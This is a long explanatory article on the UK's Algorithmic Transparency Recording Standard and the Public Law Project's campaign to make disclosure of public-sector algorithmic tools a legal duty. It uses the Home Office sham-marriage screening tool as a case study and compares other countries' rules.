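# The Public Law Project and the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

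## The transparency standard and the Public Law Project

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is the UK government's standard form for publishing what an algorithmic tool does and why a public body uses it. Each completed form, called an ATRS record, describes one tool, and the government keeps published records in a repository on its website, GOV.UK. The standard was voluntary when it appeared in November 2021. Since February 2024, government policy has required central departments to use it, but the law does not. The Public Law Project (PLP), a legal charity, has argued since 2021 that disclosure should be a legal duty and that even completed forms contain too little detail.

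### How public bodies use automated tools

Some tools make the whole decision. The Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI* (2024) gives the example of a system that assesses and approves driving licence applications with no human input. Other tools, such as one that scores an offender's risk of reoffending for a parole officer, inform an official who then decides. Public bodies also use tools to select cases for closer scrutiny. The Home Office has used one to identify possible sham marriages among couples who give notice to marry. Officials may then extend a couple's notice period and investigate them, and PLP counts that preliminary step as a decision in its own right.

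PLP calls all of this automated decision-making (ADM), which it defines as any case where "an automated system performs at least part of the decision-making process". The safeguards in data protection law are narrower. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that since 5 February 2026 people have had specific safeguards against significant decisions that a system takes on its own using personal data. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, they can get information about the decision, put their side, have a human intervene and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply where an official is meaningfully involved, even if the software materially influenced the outcome, so they cover the driving licence applicant but not the offender with the risk score.

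That gap matters because assisted decisions can be among the most serious. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by MPs and peers, records evidence of AI profiling prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee added that people often do not know AI is affecting them.

### Where the standard came from

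In 2020 nobody had a reliable count of the algorithms in use across the British public sector. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the government's expert body on data and AI, complained about this in its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, published that November. The review cited two counts that measured different things, neither of them from the government. A *Guardian* investigation had found privately built risk-assessment tools in some 140 of 408 councils, and the Data Justice Lab, a research group, had found 53 of 96 local authorities using algorithms for prediction, risk assessment or help with decisions.

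In Recommendation 16, the CDEI proposed a "mandatory transparency obligation" on all public sector organisations whose algorithms significantly influence significant decisions about individuals. They would have to publish, without being asked, how they decided to use the algorithm, what type of algorithm it was, where it fitted into the overall decision and what they had done to treat people fairly. The CDEI wanted the government to define the obligation more precisely and pilot it first.

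Public distrust helped advance the idea of a transparency standard. In *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, CDEI officials Aston and Durkee cite the 2020 exam grades, which regulators awarded with the help of statistical models, as perhaps the best-known case of an algorithm that needed public confidence. In its 2020 National Data Strategy, the government promised to look into transparency mechanisms, and in its 2021 National AI Strategy it promised a cross-government standard.

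On 29 November 2021 the UK government released the Algorithmic Transparency Standard, as it was then called, which had much of the content of Recommendation 16 but was not mandatory. The Central Digital and Data Office, a unit of the Cabinet Office, had designed it with the CDEI. The government's announcement cited the CDEI's call for a mandatory duty and promised pilots. Officials were also analysing replies to a consultation on data protection reform, which had closed ten days earlier and included a proposal to introduce transparency reporting on public sector algorithms.

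More than ten teams piloted the form between January and June 2022, producing six published records. The Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator), the Food Standards Agency and police forces took part. In an entry for the OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* page, officials acknowledged that because the standard was voluntary, uptake would depend on "the appetite of public sector teams". They also said the project might fail if the pilot included too few high-impact tools.

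The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) and the Central Digital and Data Office put a draft revision of the standard on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2022, according to the CDEI's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (2022). They published the revised version under its present name in January 2023. The CDEI later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to that unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024), the two units opened a larger repository in March 2024 and changed the form to separate information on models from information on datasets. The teams behind the standard are now in the Government Digital Service.

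### Which tools count, and what a record contains

Under the UK government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023, since updated), a tool falls within the standard if it has a "significant influence" on how a public body makes decisions that affect the public, even indirectly, or if members of the public interact with it directly. To judge public effect, the body considers whether the tool could materially affect people or organisations, have a legal or economic impact on them, affect their rights, or change who is eligible for a programme.

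Whether the transparency standard covers a tool usually depends more on how the tool is used than on how complex it is. The standard covers a machine learning score that helps a department decide who qualifies for benefits, as well as a chatbot on a council's website. It probably doesn't cover software that turns scanned documents into text for an archive. It might cover the same software if a department used it on paper application forms, because it could misread some people's handwriting and hurt their chances.

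This test covers the risk scores and sorting tools that Article 22C leaves out, which is a large part of the standard's value. It also depends on the meaning of "significant", which the public body is the first to decide for its own tools.

A record has two tiers. Tier 1 is for the general public and gives the tool's name, a short description, a web address and a contact email, ideally with no more than a couple of sentences per answer. Some descriptions are very plain. In *How is AI being used in UK government?*, the law firm Burges Salmon quotes one from December 2024 for a chatbot that filters and resolves public enquiries and passes people to a live adviser where necessary.

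Tier 2 is for journalists, campaigners and other public bodies. The guidance includes a worked example that goes through the whole form for an invented "Y Council", which uses an algorithm to allocate secondary school places. The example shows what officials hoped to receive, not what any department has published.

| Section of Tier 2 | What the public body enters | Y Council's entries |
|---|---|---|
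| Owner and responsibility | Organisation, team and senior responsible owner; any outside supplier, its role, the procurement procedure and its access to data | The school admissions team, under the Head of Education Division; a supplier called AI Tools UK |
| Description and rationale | Detailed description (optional), scope, benefits, previous process, alternatives considered | The main annual admissions round only; replaces spreadsheets that depended on one member of staff |
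| Decision-making process | How the tool fits into the decision, what it shows officials, human review, scale of use, training, appeals | About 3,000 allocations a year; officers can override the tool; families have two weeks to appeal |
| Technical specification and data | System design, phase and maintenance; each model's task, inputs, outputs, type and performance; the source, size, sensitive attributes, collection and storage of the data | One model estimates travel times and another applies the admissions rules; the data include religion and disability |
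| Risks, mitigations and impact assessments | Title, summary, date and link for each assessment; each risk and the response to it | Two assessments from December 2021; a risk that estimated travel times are wrong for some children |

The last row lists impact assessments, in which a public body examines a tool's risks to personal data (a data protection impact assessment) or to equality (an equality impact assessment). These often contain more information than the record, so a working link to them is useful.

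Some of the entries would be useful to an outsider. Under model performance, Y Council says it tests whether children's chances of getting a preferred school are independent of sex and religion, and reconfigures the model if the score falls below 0.85. Other fields let a public body disclose little. The detailed description is meant to cover the tool's "logic, rules and criteria", but it is optional, and Y Council enters "n/a". For the model's design, a body need only give the type of model, such as a random forest classifier, from which a rejected applicant could learn nothing about why they were rejected.

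Once a team has the information to hand, writing a record takes about three to five hours. The central ATRS team then checks that the language is clear and that the public body has completed every applicable field, but it does not check the tool itself. Public bodies may redact fields, for example where detail would help people evade a fraud check. A published record is therefore the public body's own account of its tool, and nobody outside that body has necessarily tested it.

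### The Public Law Project and its register

According to the Public Law Project's (PLP) *Who we are*, the charity began in 1990 and works through litigation, research, policy advocacy, events and training. Public law governs what the state may do and how people can challenge it. Much of PLP's work concerns immigration and welfare, and it counts its challenge to the previous government's Rwanda immigration policy among its recent successes.

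The Public Law Project (PLP) says automated decision-making could be "a force for good" under the right rules. In *Public law litigation in the automated state*, it credits automation with "huge potential" to make decisions more efficient, accurate and even transparent. PLP does not oppose automation in government as such. Its complaint starts from a practical problem for lawyers, because nobody can challenge a system without knowing that it exists.

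*Automated state decision-making*, an article for barristers by PLP researcher Leslie, describes how PLP pieces together evidence that public bodies are using automated tools. PLP reads caseworkers' manuals and inspectors' reports for phrases like "decision support", or for references to claims being "flagged" by a person or system. It also looks for decisions made too quickly, or in numbers too large, for the staff available. It then seeks the impact assessments. Public bodies have no general duty to publish these, so PLP often has to request them under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA), which lets anyone request information held by public bodies, subject to exemptions and a cost limit. Departments sometimes refuse because they say disclosure would prejudice law enforcement, or they send heavily redacted pages. An affected person can also request their own data, but PLP must first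 identify someone who agrees to do so, and the response covers only that person's case.

PLP published its findings in a public database, the Tracking Automated Government (TAG) Register, on 9 February 2023. Each entry covers how the tool works, the factors it relies on and what is known about any unequal effects on different groups. Entries include a warning where there is a risk of discrimination or no impact assessment. PLP also grades each tool's transparency as low, medium or high.

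The register opened with 41 tools, and the Public Law Project (2023) had expanded it to 55 by October of that year. At the launch, Ariane Adam, the charity's legal director, pointed out that the government had explained only six tools under its own standard. The comparison is a little unfair to the government because those six came from a small pilot, but the charity still knew of far more tools than the official scheme had disclosed.

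*Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making*, a post by Stuart on the welfare advice site rightsnet, gives a fuller breakdown of PLP's figures from 2 August 2024, when the total was still 55. PLP rated 38 tools low for transparency, 16 medium and one high. It had taken FOI requests to uncover 46 of the tools (83.6 per cent) or to understand them more fully. Just under half, 27 tools, had a publicly available assessment of their effect on people with protected characteristics such as race or disability.

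PLP's latest count, "as of 2025", is again 55. PLP says the register covers only a small share of the systems in use. The total has probably stayed flat for so long because a charity can only do so much investigating, and it isn't evidence that the state has stopped automating. The grades are PLP's own judgements and cover only the tools it managed to find, so the register cannot show what proportion of all government tools are opaque.

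### Guidance, policy and statutory duty

PLP and the government agree that public bodies should publish information about their algorithmic tools, but disagree about what should happen when a body does not. The answer depends on what kind of rule the ATRS is.

The standard is still only "recommended" for councils, police forces and most of the wider public sector, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, so these bodies break no rule if they disregard it.

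The requirement on central government is a policy, meaning an instruction from the centre to departments, and its terms are in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). The centre can put pressure on departments, mostly through money. PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reported that the guidance on departments' digital spending now requires them to comply. Courts sometimes hold a public body to its published policy, but the body can depart from it for a good reason, and ministers can rewrite or withdraw it without asking Parliament.

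A statutory duty is an obligation set by an Act of Parliament or by regulations, which a court or regulator can enforce. No such duty covers the state's use of ADM as a whole. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, has found "no specific legal framework governing the use of ADM by the state", as quoted by Local Government Lawyer. FOIA does create such a duty for information requests. If a department refuses a request, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure, and either side can then appeal to a tribunal. Someone who looks for an ATRS record and finds none has no equivalent way to make the department publish one.

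## 2021 to 2023: PLP's case against a voluntary standard

The Public Law Project (PLP) was already arguing for compulsory disclosure when the government launched the transparency standard. On 19 November 2021, ten days before the launch, PLP responded to the government's consultation on data protection reform in *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's consultation 'Data: a new direction'*. It commented on the first version of the standard's form in *Algorithmic Transparency Standard Pilot* on 28 February 2022, and responded to the government's white paper on AI regulation in June 2023 (Public Law Project, 2023). PLP's demands grew over those 19 months, though its reasoning changed little.

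### The argument for a legal duty

PLP's argument starts from duties that judges have already developed. Under the rules of procedural fairness, a public body must generally give people the gist of the case against them in time for them to respond, and it may also have to give reasons for its decision. If someone challenges the decision in court, the duty of candour requires the body to explain honestly how it decided. PLP argues that these duties still apply when software helps make a decision, and wrote in 2021 that secrecy about automated tools "may well contravene" them.

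PLP had reason to hedge. In 2023 it described challenges to automated decisions as one of the most uncertain areas of public law, because the few cases brought were settling before reaching court. The existing duties also mainly help someone who already knows about a decision and wants to contest it, and give much weaker support to a general duty to publish a list of tools.

Most outsiders have to rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which PLP called "deeply unsatisfactory" for this purpose. Departments often extended the 20-day time limit, and replies could arrive months late. PLP often got useful information only after asking for an internal review, if at all. Requesters also usually need a lead from a public document. Broad requests, such as one for a list of all Home Office systems that sort applications into categories, tend to fail under section 12 of the Act, the cost limit. For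 central government the limit is £600, or 24 hours of work at £25 an hour. Narrower requests can fail under section 31, the law enforcement exemption.

PLP did not expect departments to provide the missing information voluntarily. In 2022 it wrote that, in its experience, they were "generally unwilling to share information about their algorithmic tools". It also feared that they would use a published record as an excuse to refuse FOIA requests. PLP concluded that Parliament would have to legislate.

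That conclusion goes a little further than PLP's evidence, which showed that departments disclosed little when disclosure was voluntary. Many of the examples came from fraud and immigration work, where officials have the most reason to be guarded. PLP had not shown how departments would respond to a firm instruction from the centre of government without a statute behind it.

### How the demands grew

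In 2021 PLP accepted that public bodies probably used many automated systems, often for routine administration, and that registering all of them might not be "helpful or proportionate". It therefore asked for a duty that covered at least high-risk systems, broadly and flexibly defined. It also accepted that some exemptions might be necessary and that law enforcement bodies might need to give less detail. But it wanted the existence of a tool to be public in every case, and it wanted people to be able to challenge a refusal to publish other details, perhaps before the Information Commissioner.

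Three months later PLP dropped the high-risk threshold, without explaining why. Its 2022 proposals covered all tools "involved in decision making with potential public effect", including those of private organisations that carry out public functions. No public body would be exempt from submitting information. The operator of the standard could grant limited exemptions from publication, and an independent regulator could review its decisions. Public bodies would have to update their entries periodically, for example every six months, and after any significant change.

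Separating submission from publication was an improvement on FOIA, where the department that wants to withhold information makes the first decision. Under PLP's scheme, somebody outside the department would at least know about every tool. But the operator at the time was a unit of the Cabinet Office, so the independent review would have been an important check on one part of government judging another's request for secrecy.

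PLP also objected to how the pilot prioritised tools. To get priority, a tool had to meet a technical condition as well as conditions about its public effect and its role in decisions. PLP wanted the technical condition removed, because a simple set of rules can affect someone's rights as much as machine learning can. The current guidance is closer to PLP's view.

By June 2023 PLP wanted public bodies to notify people whenever automation contributed to a decision about them, as Canadian and French rules already required. A public register is of little use to people who don't know to check it.

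### What the form left out

PLP's second criticism was that even a compulsory form would require too little operational detail, meaning the information a person needs to understand and contest a decision. Tier 1, the public summary, called for an explanation of how the tool worked but did not mention its criteria or rules. At Tier 2, a public body could apparently provide a technical specification by entering a label such as "deep neural network". Another field was for a link to documentation on the system's architecture, and PLP pointed out that a screenshot of the file names in a private code repository might be enough.

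The pilot form also had no rule on updates and few questions about how a tool performed after its launch. PLP wanted departments to publish their monitoring data alongside their impact assessments. It compared decisions involving these tools with decisions on paper, where people applying for a visa or a benefit can usually read the policy that officials will apply and prepare accordingly.

PLP repeated much of this in June 2023 in almost the same words, although officials had revised the form that January. Some of these criticisms no longer apply, because the current form asks about model performance and maintenance. But the field for a tool's rules and criteria is optional, so PLP's main complaint still applies.

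Its most ambitious proposal was the executable version, a copy of a tool that outsiders can run on their own inputs. Suppose a council uses software to assess applications for a hardship payment. The council would publish a working copy that hid the code and ran separately, so that using it could not affect the live system. An applicant whom the council had turned down would enter her details, run the copy and get the same refusal. She would then change only one entry, such as her monthly rent, and run it again. If the refusal became an approval, she would know that her rent had made the difference, and she could check whether the council had recorded it correctly.

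PLP argues that this is the closest equivalent to a written policy, because an ordinary person can use it to test an official explanation. There is a partial precedent in a 2008 case that PLP cites, in which the Court of Appeal held that NICE, which assesses medicines for the health service, should have given the drug company Eisai a fully executable copy of its economic model. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained enough information to rebuild an algorithm that Dutch municipalities had used against welfare fraud, so that people could generate their own risk scores.

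The method works best on tools with a few clear inputs. Where many inputs interact, changing one at a time can give a misleading picture. Testing also cannot establish whether a criterion is fair. PLP only invited the Cabinet Office to consider requiring executable versions.

### The Home Office's sham-marriage tool

The tool PLP knows best is one that helps the Home Office decide which engaged couples to investigate. The department began using it in 2019, according to BBC News' *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. When a couple gives notice to marry, the registrar must refer them to the Home Office if one of them is a foreign national with limited or no immigration status. In England and Wales, the couple's details and any suspicions the registrar has written down go electronically to the tool. It compares them with a set of risk factors and marks the case green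 or red.

A green result ends the matter for the time being. After a red one, officials can extend the notice period and investigate. The Public Law Project's *Written evidence (NTL0046)*, which it sent to a House of Lords committee in September 2021, describes interviews and home visits as part of these investigations. Couples who refuse to cooperate cannot marry. If officials decide the relationship is a sham, the couple can still marry, but one or both may face removal from the country.

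*The Home Office Laboratory* gives 16,600 notifications involving a non-European national in a 12-month period across 2019 and 2020, of which the Home Office investigated 1,299. The news site openDemocracy obtained records for 2016 to 2022 that show about 15,000 investigations and 1,319 findings of a sham marriage, or roughly one finding for every eleven investigations. Some of those cases predate the tool, so the figures can't measure its accuracy, but they suggest that most investigations ended without such a finding.

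PLP asked for the tool's impact assessments in November 2020. The Home Office sent an equality impact assessment with the eight criteria blacked out. Three of them eventually became public. They were the registrar's observations of the couple, the number of trips the couple had taken together and the difference in their ages. The Home Office said that it did not use nationality as a criterion, but a graph in the assessment showed that 20 to 25 per cent of couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner failed, compared with around 15 per cent of those with a Pakistani partner and 10 per cent of those with an Indian partner. Jack Maxwell, then a research fellow at PLP, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) that the department's analysis of these risks was "inadequate".

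Further requests took until October 2022. According to an article published by Legal Action Group, the tool is a random forest classifier, a type of machine learning model that combines many decision trees, and bias in its historical training data was a continuing concern. In early 2023 the Home Office revealed that the tool now used six criteria instead of eight. It did not tell PLP when or why it had changed the criteria, or whether the three known ones were still in use.

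The Home Office published no record for the tool under the voluntary scheme. The table shows what a couple could have learned from a complete record.

| What the couple would want to know | What they could find in a record | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Did software mark our case red? | A description of the tool and its place in the process | Notice that it had played a part in their own case |
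| What counted against us? | The type of model, the data it uses and perhaps some criteria | Any redacted criteria, and the details the registrar entered about them |
| Does it treat some nationalities worse? | A summary of the equality assessment, ideally with a link | Full results by nationality and a justification for the differences |
| Did an official check the result? | The general procedure for human review | Proof that an official had reviewed their case |
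| Is this information up to date? | The tool's current phase and how staff maintain it | The date of each change to the criteria, and the reason |

Even a minimal record would have spared PLP much of its two years of requests, since the type of model and the review procedure both belong on the form. It would have helped the couple less. An executable version would have helped them only partly with the second question. They could have entered their ages and trips, but they would not have known what the registrar had written about them.

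### Gaming, confidentiality and cost

The Home Office withheld the criteria because it believed people would use them to cheat, which is usually called gaming. PLP answered this objection in late 2022 in *Governance of AI*, its evidence to a committee of MPs. It argued that people cannot change some characteristics, such as their nationality. Even where they can change their behaviour, it argued, a list of criteria is not much help unless they also know how the tool combines them. PLP complained that the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ignored these distinctions and gave blanket refusals.

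PLP tested the argument by appealing for disclosure of the remaining marriage criteria, but not their weightings. It lost in the First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023), where the panel read the criteria in private and found it "predictable" that people would adapt their behaviour or answers. PLP appealed again, and Judge Citron dismissed that appeal on 28 February 2024 in the Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024).

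Citron found a gap in PLP's evidence. Its two expert witnesses, the computer scientist Reuben Binns and the public lawyer Joe Tomlinson, had concentrated on couples who change their own behaviour and said less about people who lie, or about criminal gangs that choose whom to pair up. A gang cannot change anyone's age, but it can pair people of similar ages. So PLP's point about fixed characteristics is weak against organised fraud, at least for this tool. The witnesses also had to discuss the criteria without having seen them.

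The government had not proved much either. Nobody produced an example of couples evading the tool after the Home Office released three criteria. Citron was deciding only whether the first tribunal had made a legal error, and held that the tribunal could reach its conclusion without such an example. The case mostly establishes that a department needs little evidence to refuse a request of this kind.

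The request took 39 months and most of the criteria stayed secret, which supports PLP's argument about FOIA. But the outcome also raises a problem for PLP's proposed remedy. PLP had suggested modelling the exemptions in a new law on those in FOIA, and an operator applying them could well have withheld the same criteria. Executable versions would create another problem. PLP had assured the tribunal that the weightings would stay secret, but anyone with a working copy could estimate them by changing one input at a time. Exempting law enforcement tools would remove this conflict, but couples would then not get a copy.

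The first tribunal accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", meaning that a rule which looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. This remark came in a case about access to information, so it is not a ruling that the tool breaks equality law. PLP announced a separate legal challenge to the tool that month. The panel doubted that disclosure would help anyone understand the problem, but Binns's evidence on this point was more convincing. He explained that an analyst who has a list of inputs, even without their weightings, can look for any that stand in for nationality and ask whether a less harmful input would serve the same purpose.

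PLP says much less about commercial confidentiality. In 2021 it listed this among the reasons departments and their contractors withhold information, but did not develop a reply. An executable version would partly answer the objection by keeping a supplier's code private, though a competitor could still learn something from running it.

PLP had relied on the high-risk threshold to limit the administrative burden, but later abandoned it. A basic record takes only a few hours to write, so a wider duty need not be very burdensome. Regular updates, monitoring data and working copies of software would take considerably more work, and PLP did not estimate how much. By 2023 PLP was recommending that the amount of disclosure should depend on a tool's expected impact, which is more practical than requiring full disclosure for every tool.

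### Support in the Lords, and the government's refusal

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee shared PLP's concerns in *Technology rules?*, published on 30 March 2022 (UK Parliament, *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights*, 2022). The peers cited PLP's evidence that secrecy was a "major challenge". They described a "new Wild West" in which technology had outpaced public awareness and legislation (Legal Futures, *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*).

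The committee wanted full participation in the transparency standard to be mandatory, with penalties for public bodies that failed to complete their entries. According to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies*, the duty would cover all advanced algorithms used in applying the law that had direct or indirect implications for individuals. PLP's proposal a month earlier was broader and covered simple tools and every kind of public service. However, PLP's list of proposals for the pilot did not include penalties.

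The government had itself proposed compulsory transparency reporting, but it decided not to legislate. Its response to the data consultation on 17 June 2022, which PLP quotes, reported that most respondents agreed with the proposal and thought it would improve public trust, but said the government did "not intend to take forward legislative change at this time". People who answer consultations are not a representative sample of the public, so the majority is weak evidence of wider opinion. Neither the data protection bill that followed nor the white paper of March 2023 included a duty to report.

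The voluntary scheme continued, but the number of records rose only from six in the pilot to seven by March 2024. Many of the seven described low-impact tools. None came from the Home Office or the DWP, which had been trialling a machine learning model to detect fraud in Universal Credit claims since at least 2022.

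## From 2024: a requirement in policy and the call for one in law

The government made the transparency standard compulsory for its own departments on 6 February 2024, without legislating. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced the change in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its reply to the white paper consultation that PLP had answered the previous June. In paragraph 44, DSIT promised to make use of the ATRS "a requirement for all government departments" and to extend this to the wider public sector over time.

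Ministers accepted in the same document that AI would eventually need legislation everywhere, but only "once understanding of risk has matured". That is a reasonable argument for waiting to legislate on powerful general-purpose models, which took up much of the document. It is a weaker reason not to legislate for a disclosure form, because a list of the tools in use would help the government understand the risks.

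DSIT justified the new requirement by pointing to a successful pilot. In *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, Sanchez-Graells replied that hardly anyone had used the standard outside the pilot projects. He also wondered how many records the departments would publish even under a requirement.

Officials then had to work out what the requirement meant. In March 2024 the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit began inviting teams to join cohorts that would write their records side by side over about nine weeks. The scope and exemptions policy set out the full terms on 17 December 2024, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government.

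### Who must publish, and what they may withhold

The UK government policy applies to all ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and to arm's-length bodies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public, such as HM Land Registry. The first phase covered HM Revenue and Customs and 16 ministerial departments, including the Home Office and the DWP. The policy does not apply to organisations outside the Freedom of Information Act.

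The mandate does not cover councils or police forces. DSIT pointed out in its *Response* to an information request that policing is operationally independent of government. A policy cannot easily replace a statute here, because ministers cannot instruct police forces, whereas Parliament can pass laws that bind them.

Departments must publish a record for any tool in scope that has reached the pilot stage or full use. The policy's examples include a tool that scores the risk of harm associated with a detainee, a customs scan that helps officers decide whom to search, and a language model that summarises public consultation responses for officials. Departments do not need to publish a record when a civil servant uses Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting, or when a team forecasts overall demand for a service. The policy defines a tool as something that uses "complex algorithms", so a department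 could argue that a simple set of rules falls outside it.

To decide what to withhold, a department imagines that someone has made a FOIA request for a complete internal copy of the record. If it would release the whole copy, it publishes the whole record. If it would redact some passages, it removes them or makes them more general. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing. The policy describes this last case as rare.

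One important advantage over FOIA is that each tool needs only one record, so departments cannot rely on the cost limit that had blocked many of PLP's broad requests. The policy also warns departments against claiming commercial confidentiality too freely, and suggests that when inviting bids they tell suppliers to expect disclosure.

However, each department applies the test to itself. According to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), each organisation also maps its own tools. It can ask the central ATRS team for advice, but the policy does not provide for anyone outside government to review an exemption. When a department withholds a whole record, the public cannot tell from the published records whether the department withheld it or forgot to write one.

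The policy has no penalty for departments that fail to publish. The main pressure comes from the Treasury-style checks on digital spending described in the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025). Departments making the riskier spending requests must explain how they are meeting the commitment, which they can do by showing a plan to publish. A department that answers "no" must give its reasons, but under the guidance this "will not lead to an automatic rejection". The check applies only when a department asks for money, so it puts little pressure on a team whose tool is already running.

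| Term | PLP's 2022 proposals | The government's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An Act of Parliament | An instruction to departments |
| Bodies | All public bodies, and private organisations carrying out public functions | Central departments and public-facing arm's-length bodies |
| Tools | All tools involved in decisions with potential public effect | Tools with a significant influence on such decisions, or that deal directly with the public |
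| Secret tools | The public body still submits the information, even if nobody publishes it | No duty to submit a record that the department considers wholly exempt |
| Who decides on exemptions | The operator of the standard, with review by an independent regulator | The department, with advice from the ATRS team if it asks |
| Updates | Periodically, for example every six months, and after significant changes | When the department retires the tool; no regular interval |
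| Failure to comply | No specific penalty | No specific penalty; questions during spending approval |

The two sides mostly agree on which tools matter. They disagree much more about exemptions, and would still disagree about them if the government extended its policy to every council and police force.

### The joint letter and the amendment it backed

PLP had already held a private roundtable of lawyers, academics and policy researchers in early autumn 2023. Its *Developing AI regulation* (2023) lists among their questions whether a statutory duty was the best way to achieve transparency. PLP later reported that participants hesitated over a general transparency duty. They thought it would be complicated for the government to implement and would need exemptions, and they feared that so broad a duty would have little effect. They were much keener on specific duties, such as one to use the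 ATRS.

PLP asked for that specific duty in March 2024, in a joint letter to Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State. The letter, *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need for a statutory duty*, has 32 signatories, including the TUC and several trade unions, Liberty, Big Brother Watch, the Bishop of Oxford and Joe Tomlinson, one of PLP's expert witnesses in the sham-marriage case.

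The signatories welcomed the February commitment and asked Donelan to put it into the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then in the House of Lords. They pointed out that public bodies had published only seven records since the standard began, and argued that a legal duty would ensure that public authorities "can be held accountable for failure to comply". PLP objected in a separate statement that the new requirement would be "in guidance only".

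The seven records were good evidence against a voluntary scheme, but they could not show how departments would respond to the requirement, which was only a few weeks old and had no published scope yet. The argument about accountability did not depend on the number of records, because nobody outside government could enforce the requirement, however well it worked.

The letter backed Amendment 74, which Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then a Labour opposition peer, had put forward. The amendment, as set out in UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, would have required the Secretary of State to make regulations obliging departments, other public authorities and anyone exercising a public function to use the standard. Both Houses would have had to approve the regulations, which could have allowed exemptions from publication to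 protect legal proceedings, the prevention and prosecution of crime, public security or national security.

Commercial confidentiality was not on that list, so the clause was stricter on suppliers than the later policy. But it was also narrower, because it covered only tools that process personal data. It named no regulator and set no penalty, so an outsider would probably have had to ask a court to declare a department in breach, which is expensive but possible. The crime exemption might also have protected the sham-marriage criteria that PLP had just failed to obtain.

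The Conservative minister Sir John Whittingdale had rejected a similar clause from Labour's Stephanie Peacock in May 2023. *Safe, Responsible and Transparent Automated Decision Making in the Public Sector* (2024), a briefing by PLP and the law reform organisation JUSTICE, quotes his reasons. He called the ATRS "still a maturing standard" and said that putting it into law could make it harder to keep up with the technology.

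He had a point, since officials had revised the form that January and would revise it again in March 2024. But the law could require use of the standard without fixing every question on the form. JUSTICE and PLP also argued that his objection no longer applied once the government had declared the pilot a success and made the standard a requirement.

In case peers rejected the main clause, the briefing recommended three weaker ones, each designed for a different objection:

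- For a government that wanted to start with its own departments, one clause would have bound them first. Ministers could then have extended the duty to other public bodies, or explained to Parliament every six months why they had not.
- For a government that did not want the ATRS named in law, another would have listed the basic contents of a report. UK Parliament's text includes "a detailed description of the algorithmic tool, what it does, how it works".
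- The mildest clause, in UK Parliament's list for 7 February, would have let ministers postpone the whole duty for as long as they kept giving their reasons at six-month intervals.

The clause that avoided naming the ATRS would have helped an affected person more than the main clause in at least one respect. It would have made a detailed description, which is optional on the current form, compulsory, subject to the exemptions. That was closer to what PLP had been asking for since 2022.

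JUSTICE and PLP also supported a broader clause requiring public authorities to have "due regard" to whether their automated systems were responsible and minimised harm. Transparency was one of eight aims. This was close to the kind of general duty that had worried the roundtable's participants, although the clause also specifically required authorities to complete and release an impact assessment before using a system.

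The Open Data Institute (ODI) also supported the ATRS amendments, but none became law. Peers were still debating the bill's clause on automated decisions on 27 March 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024), and Westminster Brief's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* shows the bill still at its Lords committee stage. The bill fell when Parliament closed for the July general election. The government's approach had an advantage here, because the policy survived the change of government and a duty in the bill would have been lost.

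### How transparency rules work in five other jurisdictions

In October 2024 PLP published a comparison of the rules in Canada, the European Union, France, Japan and the United States. The law firm Fieldfisher did much of the legal research without charge, and PLP added its own desk research and material from its roundtables. For each jurisdiction the researchers asked which systems and bodies the rules covered, what public bodies had to disclose, what exemptions applied and whether the rules were law. They then looked at reports of how well the rules worked. For Canada and the United States they considered only the federal government.

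They distinguished transparency for the person affected by a decision from transparency for the public. A public register helps a journalist see where government uses automation, but someone refused a benefit may need a letter explaining what the software did in her case.

The Public Law Project comparison gives the most detailed figures for Canada. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, adopted in 2019, is an internal government rule rather than a statute. Federal departments must complete an impact assessment of around 80 questions before putting an automated system into use, and publish the result. For most decisions that deny someone a benefit or service, they must also explain the system's part in the decision. The Treasury Board can investigate a department that does not comply and withdraw some of its authority, but members of the public cannot enforce the directive.

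By May 2024 departments had published 21 assessments. Researchers at Western University had listed 303 systems in a Canadian version of the TAG Register, about 288 of them (95 per cent) at federal level. PLP concluded that many agencies were choosing not to comply and facing no sanction. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the 303 include pilots and systems no longer in use. But even if two thirds of the federal systems needed no assessment, the 21 assessments would cover less than a quarter of the rest.

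France has had a statutory duty of transparency since its Digital Republic Act of 2016, and it goes far beyond what the ATRS offers. Public bodies must tell people when an algorithm has contributed to an individual decision, even if an official made the final choice. They must publish the rules behind their main algorithms. On request, they must also explain how the algorithm handled a person's case, including the weight it gave each factor.

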